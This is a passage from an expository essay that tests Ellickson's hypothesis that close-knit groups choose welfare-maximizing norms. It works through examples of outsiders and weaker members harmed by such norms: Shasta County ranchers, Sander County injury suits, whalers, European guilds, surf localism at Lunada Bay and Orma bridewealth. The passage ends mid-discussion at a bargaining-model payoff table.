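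Motorists are a much clearer case. Collisions with cattle that wander onto the county's highways can injure or kill drivers. Yngvesson says that Ellickson sometimes seems to include motorists in the group whose norms allocate the damage, while stressing that they are poorly placed to act together. They should be outsiders by Ellickson's own conditions, because a driver passing through has no continuing relationship with the rancher, hears no gossip about him and has no favour to withhold. The rancher has some reason to keep his cattle off the road, because he may lose a cow, but he faces no informal pressure to count the driver's injuries too.

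The local dislike of lawsuits did not fully protect motorists either. Bob Moquet, a traditional rancher, and his brother repeatedly went to small claims court to demand payment from motorists who had killed their cattle. Ellickson describes Moquet as a deviant from rural norms, but adds that the suits were not entirely inappropriate because the defendants were truckers, whom he calls "strangers from another subculture". Suing a trucker was thus easier to defend than suing a neighbour, which was disgraceful. Ellickson also reports that the claims let traditional ranchers test a new judge's attitude to how they kept cattle, so the truckers became part of a quarrel among the residents.

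The county's most notorious quarrel was between Frank Ellis, the large operator whose cattle had eaten the baled hay, and Doug Heinz, a ranchette owner. Ellis had arrived in 1973 and Heinz in 1978. By 1981 Ellis was letting two to three thousand cattle roam, and they repeatedly damaged Heinz's property. Heinz threatened to kill them, called the sheriff and sued. He also petitioned the county board, along with dozens of other ranchette owners and at least one respected old ranching family. He settled the lawsuit for $300 for the damage and $100 for his attorney. Ellis eventually agreed to fence part of his land, but only after the animal control officer, the cattlemen's association and the board got involved. According to Brigham, the disputes ended when cattle prices fell, the banks seized Ellis's herd and Ellis left.

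Other residents dismissed both men as not understanding local ways, and Ellickson largely agreed. Yngvesson objects that the two sides were fighting over those "local ways". Traditional ranchers wanted to keep letting their cattle roam, while many newcomers and some other ranchers wanted to stop them. In her view, Ellickson treated the people in the most revealing disputes as exceptions and then described the rest as close-knit.

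### Injury claims in Sander County

Engel (1984), in *The Oven Bird's Song*, studied a place where the line between insiders and outsiders was easier to see. "Sander County" is his pseudonym for a farming county in Illinois with 20,000 to 30,000 people. Local leaders had encouraged large manufacturing plants to come, hoping to revive the economy. Many older residents resented the union members, southerners, and black and Latino workers who arrived. Engel did his fieldwork from 1978 to 1980. He sampled a fifth of the civil cases filed in 1975 and 1976, interviewed parties in 66 of them, and talked at length to 71 local observers, including ministers, farmers, lawyers and a barber.

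Long-time residents complained that people had become "sue happy", by which they meant suing over injuries. Such suits were rare, at 1.45 a year per 1,000 residents. Contract suits, mostly to collect debts, were more common, at 13.7 per 1,000 residents, but nobody complained to Engel about those.

The older residents thought an injured person should usually bear the loss, even if somebody else was partly to blame. Farm work was dangerous, and they believed careful people could avoid most accidents. They also thought money should come from hard work. One woman fell down a neighbour's basement stairs because of a badly installed door, fractured her skull and permanently lost her sense of smell. The neighbour's insurer paid $1,000 toward hospital bills of about $2,500. Her family never considered suing, or even asking for more.

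Insiders could get other help from relatives and friends. A local insurance adjuster, who knew most of the people she dealt with, also sometimes offered to pay medical bills before anyone had thought of making a claim. Newcomers were less likely to have these connections. In one case, a large trash container behind a car showroom fell on a five-year-old girl and caused internal injuries. Her mother told Engel that the family were outsiders and that even their next-door neighbours avoided them. The family sued for $150,000 and settled for $3,000.

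Engel described a similar accident to his local observers and asked what would usually happen. They thought long-time residents would blame themselves for not watching the child. Newcomers, especially factory workers, would be more likely to demand compensation, though some might simply move away. A schoolteacher said that people without an established place in the county saw the court as a "leveler", because filing a suit at least forced the other side to listen to them.

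Engel tells of a farm worker from Oklahoma who was harvesting peas for a local cannery and lay down to rest in high grass by the road. A pickup swerved slightly off the road to avoid a large combine and ran over him. His insurer sought compensation, and the case went to a jury of mostly local farmers. The driver's insurance adjuster knew every juror by first name, so her lawyers had her wait out of sight in the library. The jury awarded nothing. It may have been right, since the driver might not have been able to see a man in the grass, but the adjuster's account shows how hard it was for a stranger to get an impartial hearing.

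The debt cases also make the norm against injury suits look less like a general dislike of courts. About three-quarters of the contract cases were collections of the sort that doctors, hospitals, merchants and the telephone company brought, and the defendants tended to be newcomers or people on the margins. In injury suits, outsiders usually sued established residents or businesses. So the older residents condemned the suits that outsiders were likely to bring but approved of those that outsiders were likely to face. Engel concludes that the county's older norms clearly disadvantaged outsiders.

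The evidence for this has limits. Engel's sample included only fifteen injury cases, at least half of them between people from different counties or states. He also points out that in many places businesses sue individuals over debts and injured individuals sue whoever has money, so the pattern does not depend entirely on Sander County's norms.

The norm also cost insiders money in a way that Ellickson's hypothesis doesn't obviously explain. An airline stewardess spilled hot coffee on a Sander County woman during a trip out of state, burning her legs and permanently discolouring the skin. The woman accepted her medical expenses and the price of the week's vacation she had missed, and would not contact a lawyer. "We don't do that," she said. A larger payment from the airline would have been a pure gain to the group, so a norm that maximized members' total welfare would have stopped them from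 suing one another but not from suing airlines. Moquet's claims against truckers fit the hypothesis better than the woman's restraint does. A defender could plausibly reply that it is simpler to teach people never to sue over an injury than to teach them whom they may sue, but this is another explanation after the fact.

Sander County does not seem to have been unusual. In *States of Uncertainty* (2020), Engel recalls that he, Yngvesson and Carol Greenhouse had each studied an American town and found insiders who avoided conflict and thought only outsiders brought injury suits. Yngvesson had seen this pattern before she reviewed Ellickson's book, which may have made her quicker to recognize it in Shasta County, or readier to assume it was there.

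### Partial members and deviants

Ellickson accepts that some close-knit groups are closer than others. As Yngvesson reports, he says that relations within them can vary in intimacy and continuity. On this view, a recent arrival in Shasta County could be a member with weaker ties, and there would be no need to class everyone as either a member or an outsider.

The fifteen-person example can include this. Suppose that the outsiders' gains and losses affect the choice of norm, but only at a fraction $\lambda$ of the weight of a member's. Norm A then has a weighted total of $100 - 10\lambda$ and norm B has $120 - 50\lambda$, so norm A is ahead when

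$$100 - 10\lambda > 120 - 50\lambda, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The group should choose norm B if newcomers count for less than half as much as established members, and norm A if they count for more than half as much.

This is more realistic than a sharp boundary, but it gives a defender of the hypothesis another number to adjust. Nobody can measure $\lambda$ directly, and inferring it from the norm and then using it to explain the norm would be circular. An investigator can still predict the direction of change. The norms should become kinder to newcomers as they stay longer, make friends and start doing favours for ranchers. One could test this by comparing districts where newcomers arrived at different times. If the norms were just as hard on newcomers after twenty years of close dealings as at the start, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis.

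Ellickson's answer about the feud between Ellis and Heinz is that people who break a norm do not disprove it. This is true as a limited point, since there is a norm against theft even though there are thieves. Residents did condemn Ellis, who in Ellickson's words "came to personify the evils of a lack of neighborliness". The feud also isn't a clear example of old ranchers against newcomers, because Ellis had been in the county for only five years when Heinz arrived, and one of the old ranching families took Heinz's side.

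The hypothesis also requires informal power to be widely spread, but gossip and threats did not restrain the man who had built the largest ranching business in the county, and officials had to step in. Ellickson also needs a standard for who is a deviant other than whether the person caused trouble. If people count as members while they cooperate and as deviants once they stop, the group will always look cooperative. The interviews are good evidence that most neighbours shared a norm about stray cattle, but weaker evidence that this norm was the best one for everybody Ellickson counts as a member.

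### The whales that nobody spared

A custom on Cape Cod suggests how the interests of people outside a trade can come to count in its norms. Finback whales are exceptionally fast, so late nineteenth-century whalers killed them from a distance with explosive lances. The whale sank at once and usually washed ashore some days later, where a stranger might find it. By custom on the eastern part of the Cape, the whale belonged to the crew that had killed it, and the finder normally received a small reward. The finders were beachcombers with no connection to whaling, but Ellickson thinks whalers could hold them to the custom because the area was remote and thinly populated, and everybody had ties to everybody else. The beachcombers also had bargaining power, since they could keep quiet about a carcass or sell it.

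People who hoped to hunt the same whales in later years, or from other ports, had no such leverage. Nineteenth-century whalers used up one whaling ground after another and had to sail to ever more remote seas, yet they had no norm that limited the catch or protected females and young. Ellickson thinks this was mainly due to a lack of expertise, while Friedman, in *Reason*, thinks it was because a catch limit is useless unless everyone follows it.

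Ellickson also concedes that the whalers of southern New England may not have wanted a limit on the catch. They might have feared that ships from the southern United States, Japan or elsewhere would enter the business, and they would have had no informal control over those crews. The newcomers could then have killed any whales the New Englanders spared. The New Englanders might therefore have profited from killing as many whales as possible, as fast as possible, even if this was bad for the world as a whole.

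An example with mostly invented numbers shows how the three explanations differ. Suppose a whale is worth $2,000 dead today, but leaving it to grow and breed would add $2,500 to later catches. Whalers as a group would do better to spare it. In about 1846, the American fleet had over 700 ships and all other nations together had 230. If later catches were divided in proportion to fleet size, the payoffs from sparing the whale would be as follows.

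| Whose gain is counted | Share of later catches | Gain from sparing the whale | Gain from killing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average ship | about 1 in 930 | less than $3 | $2,000 |
| All American whalers | about three-quarters | about $1,900 | $2,000 |
| All whalers | everything | $2,500 | $2,000 |

Friedman's explanation is about the first row. A captain who spares a whale on his own gains almost nothing, so a catch limit can't start with just a few captains. Ellickson's concession is about the second row. Even if the Americans could have agreed on a limit and enforced it perfectly among themselves, they would have been slightly better off without one, and the more newcomers they expected, the less they would have gained by waiting. His main explanation is that nobody knew how whales bred or how many the world's ships were catching, so nobody could have filled in the third column.

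All three explanations predict no catch limit, so the absence of one cannot decide between them. Ellickson calls the quick kill only a plausible strategy and quotes no whaler who reasoned this way. Since the Americans had most of the ships, they also stood to suffer most of the loss if the whales ran out, so his concession depends heavily on their fear of new competitors. His point about expertise applies better to quotas than to a rule against killing calves, which needs much less science. Whichever explanation is right, the whalers' norms look good when welfare is summed over members partly because that sum leaves out the people who would have hunted the same whales later.

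### Why outsiders rarely buy a better norm

Coase's argument suggests that outsiders could pay a group to change a norm that harms them. In the fifteen-person example, the outsiders lose 40 when the group has norm B instead of norm A, and the members gain only 20. If bargaining cost nothing, the outsiders could offer the members 30 to switch to norm A. Both sides would be 10 better off, and the group would adopt the norm that was best for everybody.

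In practice, outsiders would first have to find one another, and the motorists who might hit a rancher's cattle next year do not know who they are. Even if they did, each would do best to let the others pay. Each of the five outsiders would gain 8 from the switch to the better norm, so four of them could raise 30 by paying 7.50 each and still come out slightly ahead, while the fifth benefited without paying. If two of them didn't pay, the other three would have to pay 10 each, which is more than they would gain.

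It is also unclear whom the outsiders would pay. A norm exists only because many people react to conduct in similar ways, and no member can sell the others' reactions the way a company can sell a right it owns. The outsiders would have to win over most of the ten, any of whom might hold out for more. They would then have to trust the members to keep the bargain. A member who breaks a promise to another member will face complaints for years, but outsiders may never learn that the group has gone back to its old ways, and could do little about it if they did.

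Talks can fail even when each side has a single representative. Ellickson notes that some scholars once assumed that two parties could bargain at almost no cost. By the 1980s most agreed that bargaining can be costly when neither party has anybody else to deal with. *Among the Tribes of Shasta County* quotes a 1982 article in which Cooter explained why. The main obstacle is that bargainers have reason to hide what they really intend, rather than the cost of communicating. In the example, any price between 20 and 40 would help both sides. The members will therefore say that they can't accept less than 38, and the outsiders that they can't afford more than 22. Both may hold to these claims until it is too late to make a deal.

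Neighbours in Shasta County solved such problems with a shared norm and a running account of favours, which outsiders lack. Some outsiders are also too poor to pay for relief, however much they would benefit. People not yet born, such as the whalers of the following century, cannot make an offer.

Even a successful bargain would do little for the outsiders. If they paid 30 between them, each would go from −10 under norm B to −8, because each would still suffer a harm of 2 under norm A and would pay 6. The members would go from 12 each to 13. The total for all fifteen would return to 90, but the outsiders would be paying people to harm them less. A group that learned it could collect such payments would also have a reason to keep harmful norms or threaten new ones.

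According to McAdams and Rasmusen, Ellickson and Cooter are both optimistic about norms that affect only the group's members, but pessimistic about norms between groups, where nobody has an incentive to consider the effects on the other side. The optimists and their critics agree on this point, and both should expect norm B.

How many norms affect only a group's members is still disputed. An understanding between two neighbours about who mends a fence probably affects almost no one else, but a norm about letting cattle roam also affects drivers if there is a highway nearby. Ellickson accepts that the whalers' rules for dividing a catch, which seem to concern only the crews, made overhunting more likely because they helped rival ships cooperate in killing whales.

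## Closing the group to newcomers

Outsiders would have less to fear from a group's norms if they could join the group, because its members would then have to take the outsiders' losses into account. But existing members may do better by refusing them, even when the newcomers would gain much more than the members would lose.

### Six members or ten?

The economist James Buchanan set out the basic problem in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). A club, in Buchanan's sense, is a group of people who share something and can keep others from using it, such as a swimming pool. Each new member helps pay for the pool but also takes up room in it. Growth benefits the members until the added crowding outweighs the saving, so there is a size at which each member does best.

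Suppose that $m$ fishermen share a pier. Each gets $20 - m$ from using it, because every extra boat gets in the way of the others, and upkeep costs them 36 in all, however many they are. The total they share is

$$T(m) = m(20 - m) - 36,$$

and if they split it evenly, each gets

$$\frac{T(m)}{m} = 20 - m - \frac{36}{m}.$$

An extra member reduces each of the others' shares by 1 through crowding and raises them by about $36/m^2$ through lower upkeep. The two effects balance when $m^2 = 36$, so each share is largest with six members. The total keeps growing until $20 - 2m = 0$, at ten members.

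| Members | Total | Each member's share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 48 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 60 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 64 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 60 | 5.0 |

If a fisherman without a pier earns nothing, a seventh member would gain about 7.86 by joining, and the first six would lose a total of about 0.86. The six would do better to refuse him, even though his gain would be about nine times their loss.

Ellickson's hypothesis doesn't predict the group's size, because it takes the list of members as given. The six have 48 between them now and would have only 38.4 in a group of ten. If the six are the group, a norm of turning newcomers away would therefore confirm the hypothesis, even though it leaves the ten fishermen 16 worse off in total.

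Some exclusion is useful because a group of twelve does worse in total than a group of ten, so the group should turn the last two away. In a close-knit group, crowding can also include the difficulty of keeping track of more people, as the merchants of Mexican California found during the Gold Rush. But members who consider only their own shares will stop admitting people at six.

### Paying to get in

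The four newcomers could solve the problem by paying the original six to let them in. In a group of ten, the newcomers would get 25.6 between them, while the original six would lose 9.6. An entry fee of 2.4 each would just cover that loss, and each newcomer could afford up to 6.4. With a fee of 4, each newcomer would keep 2.4, and each of the six would end up with about 9.07 instead of 8.

A fee also changes the group size the six prefer. If they can charge newcomers everything membership is worth, they collect the whole total, so they will choose the size that makes it largest, which is ten. The newcomers would then gain nothing by joining. An enforceable fee can get the size right, but how much the newcomers benefit depends on bargaining.

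A neighbourhood usually lacks a swimming club's treasurer and locked gate, so a newcomer who tries to buy acceptance faces the same obstacles as outsiders who try to buy a better norm. The neighbours also risk accepting a newcomer who promises to pay later and then doesn't. Informal groups often ask for deference or a long wait instead of payment. These can take the place of a fee, but they are a poor substitute because much of the newcomer's sacrifice does not benefit the members.

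Even an enforceable entry fee may not get a newcomer admitted if the members make their money by charging nonmembers high prices. Suppose two weavers serve a town and earn 16 each. If a third set up shop, competition would reduce each weaver's earnings to 9. The newcomer could pay at most 9 to get in, but the existing weavers would lose 14 between them, so they would refuse. Lower prices would be worth 8.5 to the town's customers, so everyone together would be 3.5 better off with a third weaver. But the customers would have to help pay the existing weavers to accept him, and they have no practical way to do that. In *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?*, the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie makes the same general point about monopolies, that ending one is efficient because the customers gain more than the monopolist loses and could in principle compensate him.

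### The Wildberg weavers

A craft guild was an association of the independent masters in one trade, usually in one town, who alone had the right to practise it there. Guilds covered most urban crafts in Europe from the Middle Ages until, in many places, the late eighteenth or nineteenth century. For a book on their economics, Ogilvie analysed 17,384 observations of guilds in 23 European societies over nine centuries. Ogilvie reports in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds* that virtually all guilds excluded women and Jews, and many turned away migrants and religious minorities. Some Spanish guilds refused boys whose skin was darker than quince jam, and some German guilds refused anyone who could not document that all eight great-grandparents were of legitimate birth.

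Ogilvie's most detailed evidence comes from Wildberg, a district in the Black Forest where people wove worsted, a light woollen cloth, for export. *Guilds, efficiency, and social capital* (Ogilvie 2004) draws on the weavers' account books, which cover 143 of the years between 1598 and 1760, along with court minutes and petitions. When the industry began in the 1560s, peasants, women, and men from other crafts took it up. Weavers of an older kind of cloth then went from house to house collecting money to lobby for exclusive rights, and the Wildberg weavers got their charter in 1597.

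The guild looks much like one of Ellickson's close-knit groups. The masters dealt in the same markets, drank at the same tavern, and went to one another's weddings and funerals. They also shared norms about who could do what. In 1598 they declared it wrong for anyone to weave without having served an apprenticeship. In 1611 the region's weavers' guilds forbade unmarried women to prepare certain yarns, on the grounds that girls should keep to domestic tasks. By 1623, members thought it "dishonourable" to pay a spinner more than the agreed maximum, and one weaver went to court to refute a rumour that he had. In the 1780s, guild masters got the local authorities to restate a ban on Jews trading outside the public markets.

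The guild was well informed about breaches of its rules. Over 95% of members attended its assemblies, held about every seven months, where each master in turn had to say whether he had anything to report. In 1752 several masters reported others for employing women to weave and comb wool. Inspectors visited the workshops to look for forbidden equipment and surplus apprentices. In 1707–8 the guild paid a weaver from outside the district to search the villages for apprentices who were not masters' sons.

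The guild fined 653 people for 85 kinds of offence. The smallest fines, about two days' earnings, were for faults such as poor-quality cloth, while the largest, about nine days' earnings, were for offences such as a master illegally employing a woman. Ogilvie uses this difference to argue against historians who think guilds existed mainly to guarantee good work. Only 12% to 35% of the articles in the weavers' charters dealt with quality. A master's widow could weave legally without formal training, while an unmarried woman who knew the work could not.

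These norms harmed the people they kept out or held down. More than half of the women in the labour force were widowed or had never married, so "keep to the house" was unrealistic advice. About 18% of spinners lived partly on begging or poor relief. When 22 merchants and dyers in nearby Calw won the sole right to export worsteds in 1650, they shut out women who had been in the business for decades. One of them, a weaver's widow named Magdalena Frohnmüller, had exported cloth in bulk in 1643, during a war.

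Ogilvie argues that the guilds needed rules to exclude women and Jews because many masters wanted to hire them and many customers wanted to buy from them. If the guilds had only reflected prejudices that everybody held, the rules would have been unnecessary. This seems right, and the fines show why the masters needed a norm. A master gained by hiring a capable woman at low wages, but the masters as a group gained if none of them did, because she might otherwise have become a competitor.

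Some of Wildberg's norms are harder to explain as protection from competition. From the 1720s the guild punished members for remote contact with the knacker, who disposed of dead animals. Touching his horse or sleeping on his lawn was enough. The knacker didn't compete with the weavers to sell cloth, though shunning him may have made them feel more respectable.

### How closed were guilds elsewhere?

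Wildberg had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, and it may have been unusual. In *Access to the Trade*, Prak, Crowston and colleagues (2018) compiled seventeenth- and eighteenth-century membership records for more than 100,000 masters and 450,000 apprentices in European towns from Bristol to Vienna. They called a guild "closed" if at least two-thirds of its entrants were insiders, meaning locals or masters' children, and "open" if at least two-thirds were outsiders. They called the rest "neutral".

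Only about one guild in five was closed, as measured by migration. Locals made up 58% of new masters in the Low Countries, 45% in England and 38% in the German lands, so the German guilds look the most open of the three. Family ties mattered less than people commonly think. Masters' children made up about a quarter of new masters in France and the Low Countries, and seldom more than a fifth in England. The German average was higher, at 44%, or 36% without Wildberg.

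A few guilds were extreme cases. In the Dutch town of 's-Hertogenbosch, every new butcher in the later eighteenth century was the son or son-in-law of a butcher, and the guild admitted some of them as toddlers. In Wildberg, masters' children made up 60% of new worsted weavers in the early seventeenth century and 91% after 1666. Prak and colleagues call Ogilvie's results there "among the most extreme cases" in their data.

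They also rightly point out that children often follow their parents into a trade without any guild to encourage them. In industrial Lancashire, where guilds played no part, more than 60% of textile workers did the same work as their fathers. A guild may therefore have been full of masters' sons because it was hard to enter, or just because members taught their sons their trade.

However, these shares show who got in and reveal little about how many people the guild kept out. Suppose the six fishermen with the pier had all come from other towns. Prak and colleagues would classify their group as completely open, but it would still be four members too small. Some guilds did restrict their numbers. For example, the metal-engravers' guild in seventeenth-century Paris allowed at most 20 masters in a city of half a million people, according to *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014). Prak and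 colleagues acknowledge that some guilds had quotas, and that a monopoly involves more than where its members come from. They reply that if a guild shared its profits among many people from outside, the word "monopoly" does not explain much. That may be true of how the profits were distributed, but customers paid the same high prices wherever the masters came from.

Their measure of kinship also misses people who married into masters' families. In the guilds they studied in Hildesheim, a small German town, 35% of new masters were masters' sons. So many others had married a master's daughter or widow that most new masters surely had some family tie.

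The two sides mostly agree about women. Prak and colleagues call women a "very large exception" to their picture of open guilds, though they think it is hard to separate the effect of guild rules from that of the wider society. They also point out that guilds varied. Parisian seamstresses, for example, got their own guild in 1675, and it soon became the largest in the city. But Ogilvie found only 55 all-female guilds and 343 mixed ones in Europe between the thirteenth and nineteenth centuries, compared with tens of thousands for men. Most other guilds gave women a place only as masters' widows, often on condition that they stayed unmarried or paid extra fees. Between 1354 and 1861, widows headed 18% of town households but only 8% of guild workshops. Some of that gap may have other causes, such as widows being poorer, but the guilds' conditions probably contributed to it.

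The broader dispute is partly about what it means for a group to be inclusive. Ogilvie (2020), in *Thinking carefully about inclusiveness*, separates three meanings:

- **Community inclusiveness** is the share of individuals who take part in running an institution.
- **Corporative inclusiveness** is how much political representation the institution itself has.
- **Societal inclusiveness** is how far the institution lets everybody in society take a full part in economic and political life.

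A guild can do well on one of these and badly on another. The Wildberg weavers' assemblies gave nearly every master a say, and guild masters sat on the local councils, but most people in the district could not become masters. The same was true of much larger towns. Ogilvie estimates that guild masters made up 12% to 13% of the inhabitants of sixteenth-century London, a high share, and at most 5% in Paris, Florence or Turin. Counted by household, the share ranges from at most 20% at the low end to 50% to 60% at the high end.

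These percentages don't measure exclusion directly either, since many householders had no wish to be shoemakers. Better evidence comes from places that loosened or abolished the restrictions. In the 1750s some Dutch towns made their guilds easier to enter, and many poorer people joined, especially women. When France abolished its guilds in 1791, tens of thousands of women and men applied to practise trades that had been closed to them. So it seems that European guilds often took in migrants and people without family connections, as Prak and colleagues say, but also kept out many people who wanted to work.

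Guilds charged entry fees, which should have helped, but the average fee was more than a year's income. In the sixteenth century, the Paris grocers charged a journeyman (a trained worker who was not yet a master) about nine years' wages. Such fees kept out anyone who could not raise the money, however productive they would have been. Guilds also refused whole categories of people at any price. This is not surprising if the masters profited from scarcity, because a newcomer could seldom pay them as much as they would lose to the extra competition.

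Town size was the best predictor of openness that Prak and colleagues found. They estimate that the share of new masters who were masters' children was about 15 percentage points lower in a town ten times as large. One reason is that big towns could grow only by taking people in. Another may be that people in small towns knew each other's business, so masters could enforce their rules more easily. If so, the conditions that Ellickson thinks produce good norms for members also help members exclude outsiders. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the two smallest towns in the data were both German.

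### Guilds had the state behind them

Guild rules were only partly norms, because the state helped to enforce them. The weavers had a government charter, which public courts upheld. In 1669 the town court fined a Wildberg weaver, Hannss Schrotter, a maidservant's yearly wage for setting his maidservant to work at a loom. In 1742 a court jailed a villager's wife for dealing in nails from elsewhere, after the local nailsmith complained. Ogilvie thinks guilds could keep their monopolies only with this sort of help, which they bought from rulers with taxes, loans and bribes. The Wildberg guild spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings on lobbying every year, and in 1689 a sixth of its members marched to Stuttgart to plead with the prince.

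So guilds are an imperfect test of Ellickson's hypothesis, which does not cover groups that use a government to overpower others. But the weavers did not rely entirely on the state: they punished many offences that appeared in no statute, and the weaver who sued over the rumour about a spinner's pay was worried about his honour as well as a fine.

Gossip, fines and disgrace could stop a master from hiring a woman, because he depended on the other masters. These penalties had much less effect on a village woman who sold nails and didn't care what the guild thought, which is why the nailsmith needed a court. The guild records are therefore good evidence that a close-knit group will develop norms against helping outsiders compete, but weaker evidence that such a group could close a whole trade on its own.

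Governments could also force guilds open. In sixteenth-century Ghent, guilds became harder to join when they had a share in running the city and easier to join when the Habsburg rulers took that power away. It is unclear how typical this was, because Prak and colleagues, who cite the case, found no statistically significant difference in openness between towns where guilds had formal power and towns where they did not.

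### Surfers and their waves

Surfers have no charter, and California's constitution guarantees public access to the whole coast, as Courthouse News notes. Yet at some surf breaks (places with good waves for surfing), the regulars drive other people away, a practice surfers call *localism*.

A good surf break is an example of Buchanan's problem, because there are only so many good waves in a morning and each extra surfer means a longer wait. Mild localism acts as an informal entry fee. Marginal Revolution's *The law and economics of surfing* (2008) quotes a list of norms for visitors, who should not arrive in a large group or compete too hard at first, and should leave most of the best waves to the locals. A visitor who follows these norms gives up waves in exchange for a place in the water. This is one of the better informal fees, because the locals get something they want and can see at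 once whether the visitor is giving it.

Where the waves are very good, locals may prefer to have no visitors. Kaffine (2009), in *Quality and the Commons*, compared 86 surf breaks along the coast of southern California. Where the waves were 10% better, the locals' informal property rights were 7% to 17% stronger, meaning they went further in claiming the break for themselves. This result was not obvious in advance, because better waves are more worth defending but also attract more people, which makes them harder to defend. Surfers do not make the waves, so strong local control probably did not cause the high quality. But the study compared places at one time, and breaks with better waves may differ in other ways, such as who lives nearby.

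We can't tell from Kaffine's result whether the exclusion was wasteful. If a break would otherwise be badly overcrowded, turning some people away could raise the total benefit, as it would for the twelve fishermen. But locals have no reason to stop at the number that is best for everyone, and those who slash tires probably aren't trying to work out what that number is.

The best-known case is Lunada Bay in Palos Verdes Estates, near Los Angeles. *The Tragicomedy of the Surfers' Commons* (Nazer 2004), a study of how surfers compete for waves, uses it as the opening example. The regulars, known as the Bay Boys, had a reputation for harassing anyone from elsewhere. For *We Dug Up the 7 Most Outrageous Cases of Surf Localism* (June 2026), the journalist Evan Quarnstrom went through city records and found 34 reports of localism since 2009. Most involve insults and threats, but some allege fist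 fights, flattened tires or racist abuse. In 2015 a woman reportedly told a group of visitors to leave unless they bought her alcohol. The alcohol would have been a kind of entry fee, but it would not have benefited the other locals and would hardly have obliged them to accept the visitors.

In February 2025 a man reported that three locals had kept him from catching any waves and threatened to fight him if he tried. These accounts are unproven, but they suggest how a group can close a resource without the state's help. Surfers can't shame a stranger who doesn't care what they think, so they resort to intimidation. This works at a bay because there are few ways in and the visitor's car is parked at the top of the cliff.

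Even here the state may have played some part. In 2016 several people who said they had suffered this treatment sued the Bay Boys and the city. Two of them, Spencer and Reed, alleged that the city had conspired "essentially to privatize Lunada Bay", as Courthouse News reports. They said the city had let the locals build a stone fort on the beach and had tolerated the harassment. The trial court dismissed the claim against the city under California's Coastal Act, but an appeal court reinstated it in February 2023. The appeal court held that the plaintiffs had "sufficiently alleged an actionable conspiracy", according to a Los Angeles Times column (2023) that quotes the ruling. The decision allowed them to pursue the claim but did not establish that the city had conspired.

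The case seems to have ended mostly in settlements. According to the Daily Journal's *Palos Verdes Estates settlement with surfers looks like a done deal*, all but one of the alleged Bay Boys settled before trial. They denied the claims but agreed to stay away from the bay for a set time. The trial against the city then went badly for the plaintiffs, and some of their own witnesses appeared hostile. The city was also close to settling. Quarnstrom puts the surfers' penalties at up to $90,000.

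The lawsuit's effect on the norm is harder to determine. Reports to the police rose from an average of 1.29 a year before it to 2.27 a year afterwards, peaking at nine in 2016. Quarnstrom suggests that victims may have become more willing to call the police, which is plausible, since the city also increased its patrols. By the end of 2026 tensions had apparently eased. In *Los Angeles County's Infamous Lunada Bay Was Pumping on Thanksgiving* (December 2026), Quarnstrom describes a surfer who filmed a whole morning's session there and put it on YouTube the next day, something few would once have dared to do. One peaceful morning is weak evidence, though, and people were still reporting harassment as recently as February.

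## Weaker parties inside the group

Even accepted members of a group may get little from its norms. Suppose two members share something worth 10, and a norm could split it 5–5, 6–4 or 4–6. All three norms produce the same total, so each maximizes the members' welfare, and Ellickson's hypothesis gives no reason to expect one over another.

A group can also raise its total welfare while leaving one member worse off, as with the rancher who had to mend his fence. In an invented example, two members can replace their current norm with either of two others.

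| Norm | First member | Second member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current norm** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Norm A** | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| **Norm B** | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Norm B is better for both members. Norm A has the same total as norm B but leaves the second member 2 worse off than under the current norm. The hypothesis predicts that the group will drop the current norm, but not whether it will adopt A or B. *Testing Rational Choice Theories of Institutional Change* discusses a political version of norm A, from McGuire and Olson's theory of how governments began. Bandits who settle among the people they rob have a reason to provide public goods, because richer producers have more to take. Total wealth rises, though some producers may end up poorer.

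Ellickson counts market values, so a bale of hay counts the same whoever owns it. Replacing wealth with welfare therefore gives no extra weight to a weaker member's gains, even though an extra bale usually matters more to someone who has few. If the measure reflected that difference, an equal split of the hay would often produce more welfare.

### Knight's bargaining account and Orma marriages

Jack Knight, an American political scientist, thinks that norms mostly reflect who had the power to hold out for what they wanted. Ensminger and Knight (1997) explain how in *Changing Social Norms*. Both sides lose if they fail to agree, but someone with more property or better alternatives loses less and can insist until the other side gives way. If the same kind of person keeps winning, people come to expect it and adjust their demands in advance, and eventually the expectation becomes a norm. Well-off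 people can also break an old norm more safely, because others are less likely to punish them.

On this view, members seek the most for themselves, not the largest total. Someone strong enough to insist on a 7–1 split would prefer it to 5–5, although it reduces the total from 10 to 8. Ensminger and Knight accept that competition can limit such losses, but only to the extent that there are many competitors, people know their alternatives, and agreements are easy to make and enforce.

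They tested the account on the Galole Orma, a herding people in north-eastern Kenya with whom Ensminger had done 43 months of fieldwork. One of their cases is bridewealth, a payment from the groom's family to the bride's, which averaged 12 to 16 cattle in the late 1970s. Older men controlled most of the cattle, men could have several wives, and families arranged most marriages. The norm therefore helped rich older men obtain wives for themselves and their sons. Young women said they would rather marry men closer to their own age.

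Young people then gained power in two ways. Young men began to earn their own money from trade, wages and government jobs, so they depended less on their fathers. Civil and Muslim courts began to support women who resisted forced marriages. By the mid-1990s bridewealth had fallen to about four cattle, and four of the ten most recent marriages in 1994 were elopements. Ensminger and Knight conclude that bridewealth declined mainly because the elders had lost bargaining power.

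They also think that rich elders created the norm, which is harder to show. In a comment published with the study, the anthropologist Thomas Håkansson calls this a chicken-and-egg question. Where families pay bridewealth, a man with more daughters than sons gets richer, so the elders' wealth may result from the norm. This objection is much weaker against their account of the decline, because the wages and court rulings came from outside the bridewealth system.

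Another commentator, Alice Schlegel, thinks conversion to Islam made the shift easier, since Islamic law requires a payment to the bride herself. But the Galole Orma converted in the 1920s and 1930s, and bridewealth was still high some forty years later. A defender of Ellickson could say instead that large cattle payments stopped being useful once people earned wages. The study can't rule this out, because the change that gave young people more power also changed their economy.

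### Labels that become classes

Knight's account starts with people who have unequal resources. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) asked whether unequal norms could emerge among people who differ only by a label. In their computer model, two agents (simulated people) meet at random and each demands 30, 50 or 70 percent of some property. If the demands add up to more than 100 percent, neither gets anything. The table gives one agent's payoff.

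| | Other demands 30 | Other demands 50 | Other demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 30** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Demand 50** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Demand 70** | 70 | 0 | 0 |

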